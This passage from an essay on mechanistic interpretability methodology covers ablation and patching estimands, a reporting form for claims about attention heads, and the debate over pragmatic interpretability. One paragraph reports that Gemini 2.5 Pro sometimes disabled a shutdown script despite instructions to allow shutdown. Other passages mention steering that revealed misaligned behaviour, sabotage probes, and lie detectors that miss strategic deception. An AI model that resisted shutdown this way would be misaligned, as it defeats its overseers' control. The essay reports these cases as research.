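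The tests copied the activations of groups of attention heads from clean prompts about indirect objects into runs on corrupted ones. For a group of 13 heads, it took 102 tests to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, and 357 to establish at least 95%. For a group of three heads, it took 110 and 840. Since both groups have a certified average recovery of at least 95%, the certificates don't settle whether the other ten heads belong in the circuit.

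Researchers can also look for failures by oversampling edits that seem likely to break an explanation. If they weight each result by the edit's intended probability divided by the probability they used to sample it, the average still estimates the original quantity. If they test many components and report the best, they also need to correct for that, for example by dividing δ by the number of components tested.

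The guarantee applies only to the stated inputs and edits. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in a layer of a digit classifier, then swapped the same values from another image into both the reduced network and the original. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed 68.9% of the time.

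The method also needs a score with fixed limits, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as 100%. This changes the estimand, so that a circuit that recovers 167% because it omits a head that opposes the right answer would get the same score as one that recovers exactly 100%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation, not whether the explanation captures the causal structure of interest.

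### A short reporting form

Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist for authors to state their estimand, the level of causal evidence their method provides, the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the limits of the claim. Asiaee's checklist adds the populations of inputs and edits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends that researchers report the intervention, thresholds, data and code in a structured format, so that an auditor can recompute the results. It also recommends first trying a method on a network whose mechanism is already known.

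A seven-item form can cover most of this. The table shows the form filled in for the claim that one attention head drives an induction latent in Gemma-2-2B. Zero ablation supported that claim, but mean ablation did not.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target question | Does head 3 in layer 12 make this latent activate when a word repeats? |
| Estimand | Average change in the latent's activation after overwriting the head's output |
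| Reference value and prompt set | Zero, on 2,000 artificial prompts that all contain a repeated word |
| Direction of patching | Removing the head's output from prompts with a repeat, not adding it to prompts without one |
| Null controls | Still needed: shuffled edits of equal size to the same head, and the same analysis on a random network |
| Second method that could disagree | Mean ablation on the same prompts: +7%, compared with −57% for zeroing |
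| Claim | Zeroing head 3 lowers this latent by 57% on these prompts, but replacing the head's output with its average there does not lower it |

The original wording, that head 3 "drives" the latent, would not fit in the last row. The form also helps identify experiments that could strengthen the claim, such as copying the head's output into prompts without a repeat and checking whether the latent activates.

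A claim about a latent has to specify which dictionary the latent comes from. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* compared its autoencoder with Gemma Scope, a published one for the same model and layer. The individual latents didn't correspond, although the 20 in each dictionary that responded most to induction had almost the same average score (0.79 and 0.78). The similar averages suggest that both dictionaries contain latents for induction, but not that head 3 affects them in the same way.

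Authors should describe the direction of patching and not just write "necessary" or "sufficient", because even guides to reporting use these words differently. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* describes denoising, which copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, as evidence of necessity and not of sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda correctly describe it as evidence of sufficiency and not of necessity.

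The verb in the claim needs similar care. In the codebook that Joshi and colleagues used to grade other papers, "encodes" signals a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. When seven language models applied the codebook to the same claims, the share they marked as going beyond the evidence ranged from 34% to 66%. Describing the edit and its effect is safer than looking for a verb that everyone will read the same way.

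*Thinking Sparks!* sets a good example by treating a large performance drop after zeroing attention heads only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal". It also discloses that mean ablation barely distinguished the heads that emerged during reasoning training from heads in the base model, since ablating either set lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper gives this as a reason for relying on zero ablation, but it is also evidence of how much the main claim depends on that method, so it belongs next to that claim.

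Completing the form doesn't prevent mistakes in the experiment, such as the misplaced ablation that Huang found in GPT-2. Negative results need checking for such mistakes too, because an ablation that shows no effect may have removed the wrong thing.

### Judging methods by their results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable task where success would be good evidence of progress towards a safety goal, and then trying the simplest methods first.

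The team argues partly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how useful an SAE with a given error would be. It learned more from practical tests, which mostly contradicted its prediction that SAE probes would generalise better than ordinary ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made it clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The new prompt directly tested the counterfactual they cared about, so they didn't need to examine the model's activations.

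Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that will still hold outside that task. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. In their view, stating the identification assumptions shows in advance which condition to check and what will go wrong if that condition fails.

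Nanda and colleagues accept much of this concern. They warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal. Practical tests exposed one of the failures that Joshi and colleagues cite, the failure of SAE probes on new data, without any theory of identification.

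The pragmatic approach works best when researchers can check the answer. For example, they can test a sabotage probe by staging sabotage and counting how much the probe catches. But Nanda and colleagues' main example is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they describe as revealing misaligned behaviour at a rate of roughly 8%. Nobody knows the correct rate for a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested, so nobody can check the 8%. Its interpretation depends on what the steering vector changed, and vectors about bookshelves have also changed a model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues' reply is strongest here, because researchers can't confirm the conclusion with a score and have to rely on their assumptions.

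*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different objection, that measurable performance will crowd out understanding when a field pursues both. This need not happen, because a proxy task can measure understanding. Nanda and colleagues give the example of auditing games, where researchers can check their answers against a known hidden goal.

### The cost of disclosure and who requires it

Filling in the form takes little time, but the experiments it calls for can take a lot of compute. Comparing a probe with 20 random networks means training 20 more small classifiers for each layer, and for a sparse autoencoder it means training 20 more autoencoders. Outside researchers can't run this control on a model whose weights are private. So it makes sense to ask for less when a paper only suggests a hypothesis, and for more when a developer uses the result to decide whether a model is safe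 to release. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill a compulsory section with standard phrases. They want reviewers to look for specific assumptions and for findings that would count against them. Reviewers would need clearer rules than the audit had, because its coders often disagreed about what counts as disclosure.

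There is no good evidence that any journal, AI developer or outside evaluator requires this kind of reporting. Lin and Liu ask NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three major machine-learning conferences, to add their norm to existing submission checklists. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* calls on researchers to develop shared guidelines through continuous review. For now, disclosure depends mainly on authors and on reviewers who ask for it.
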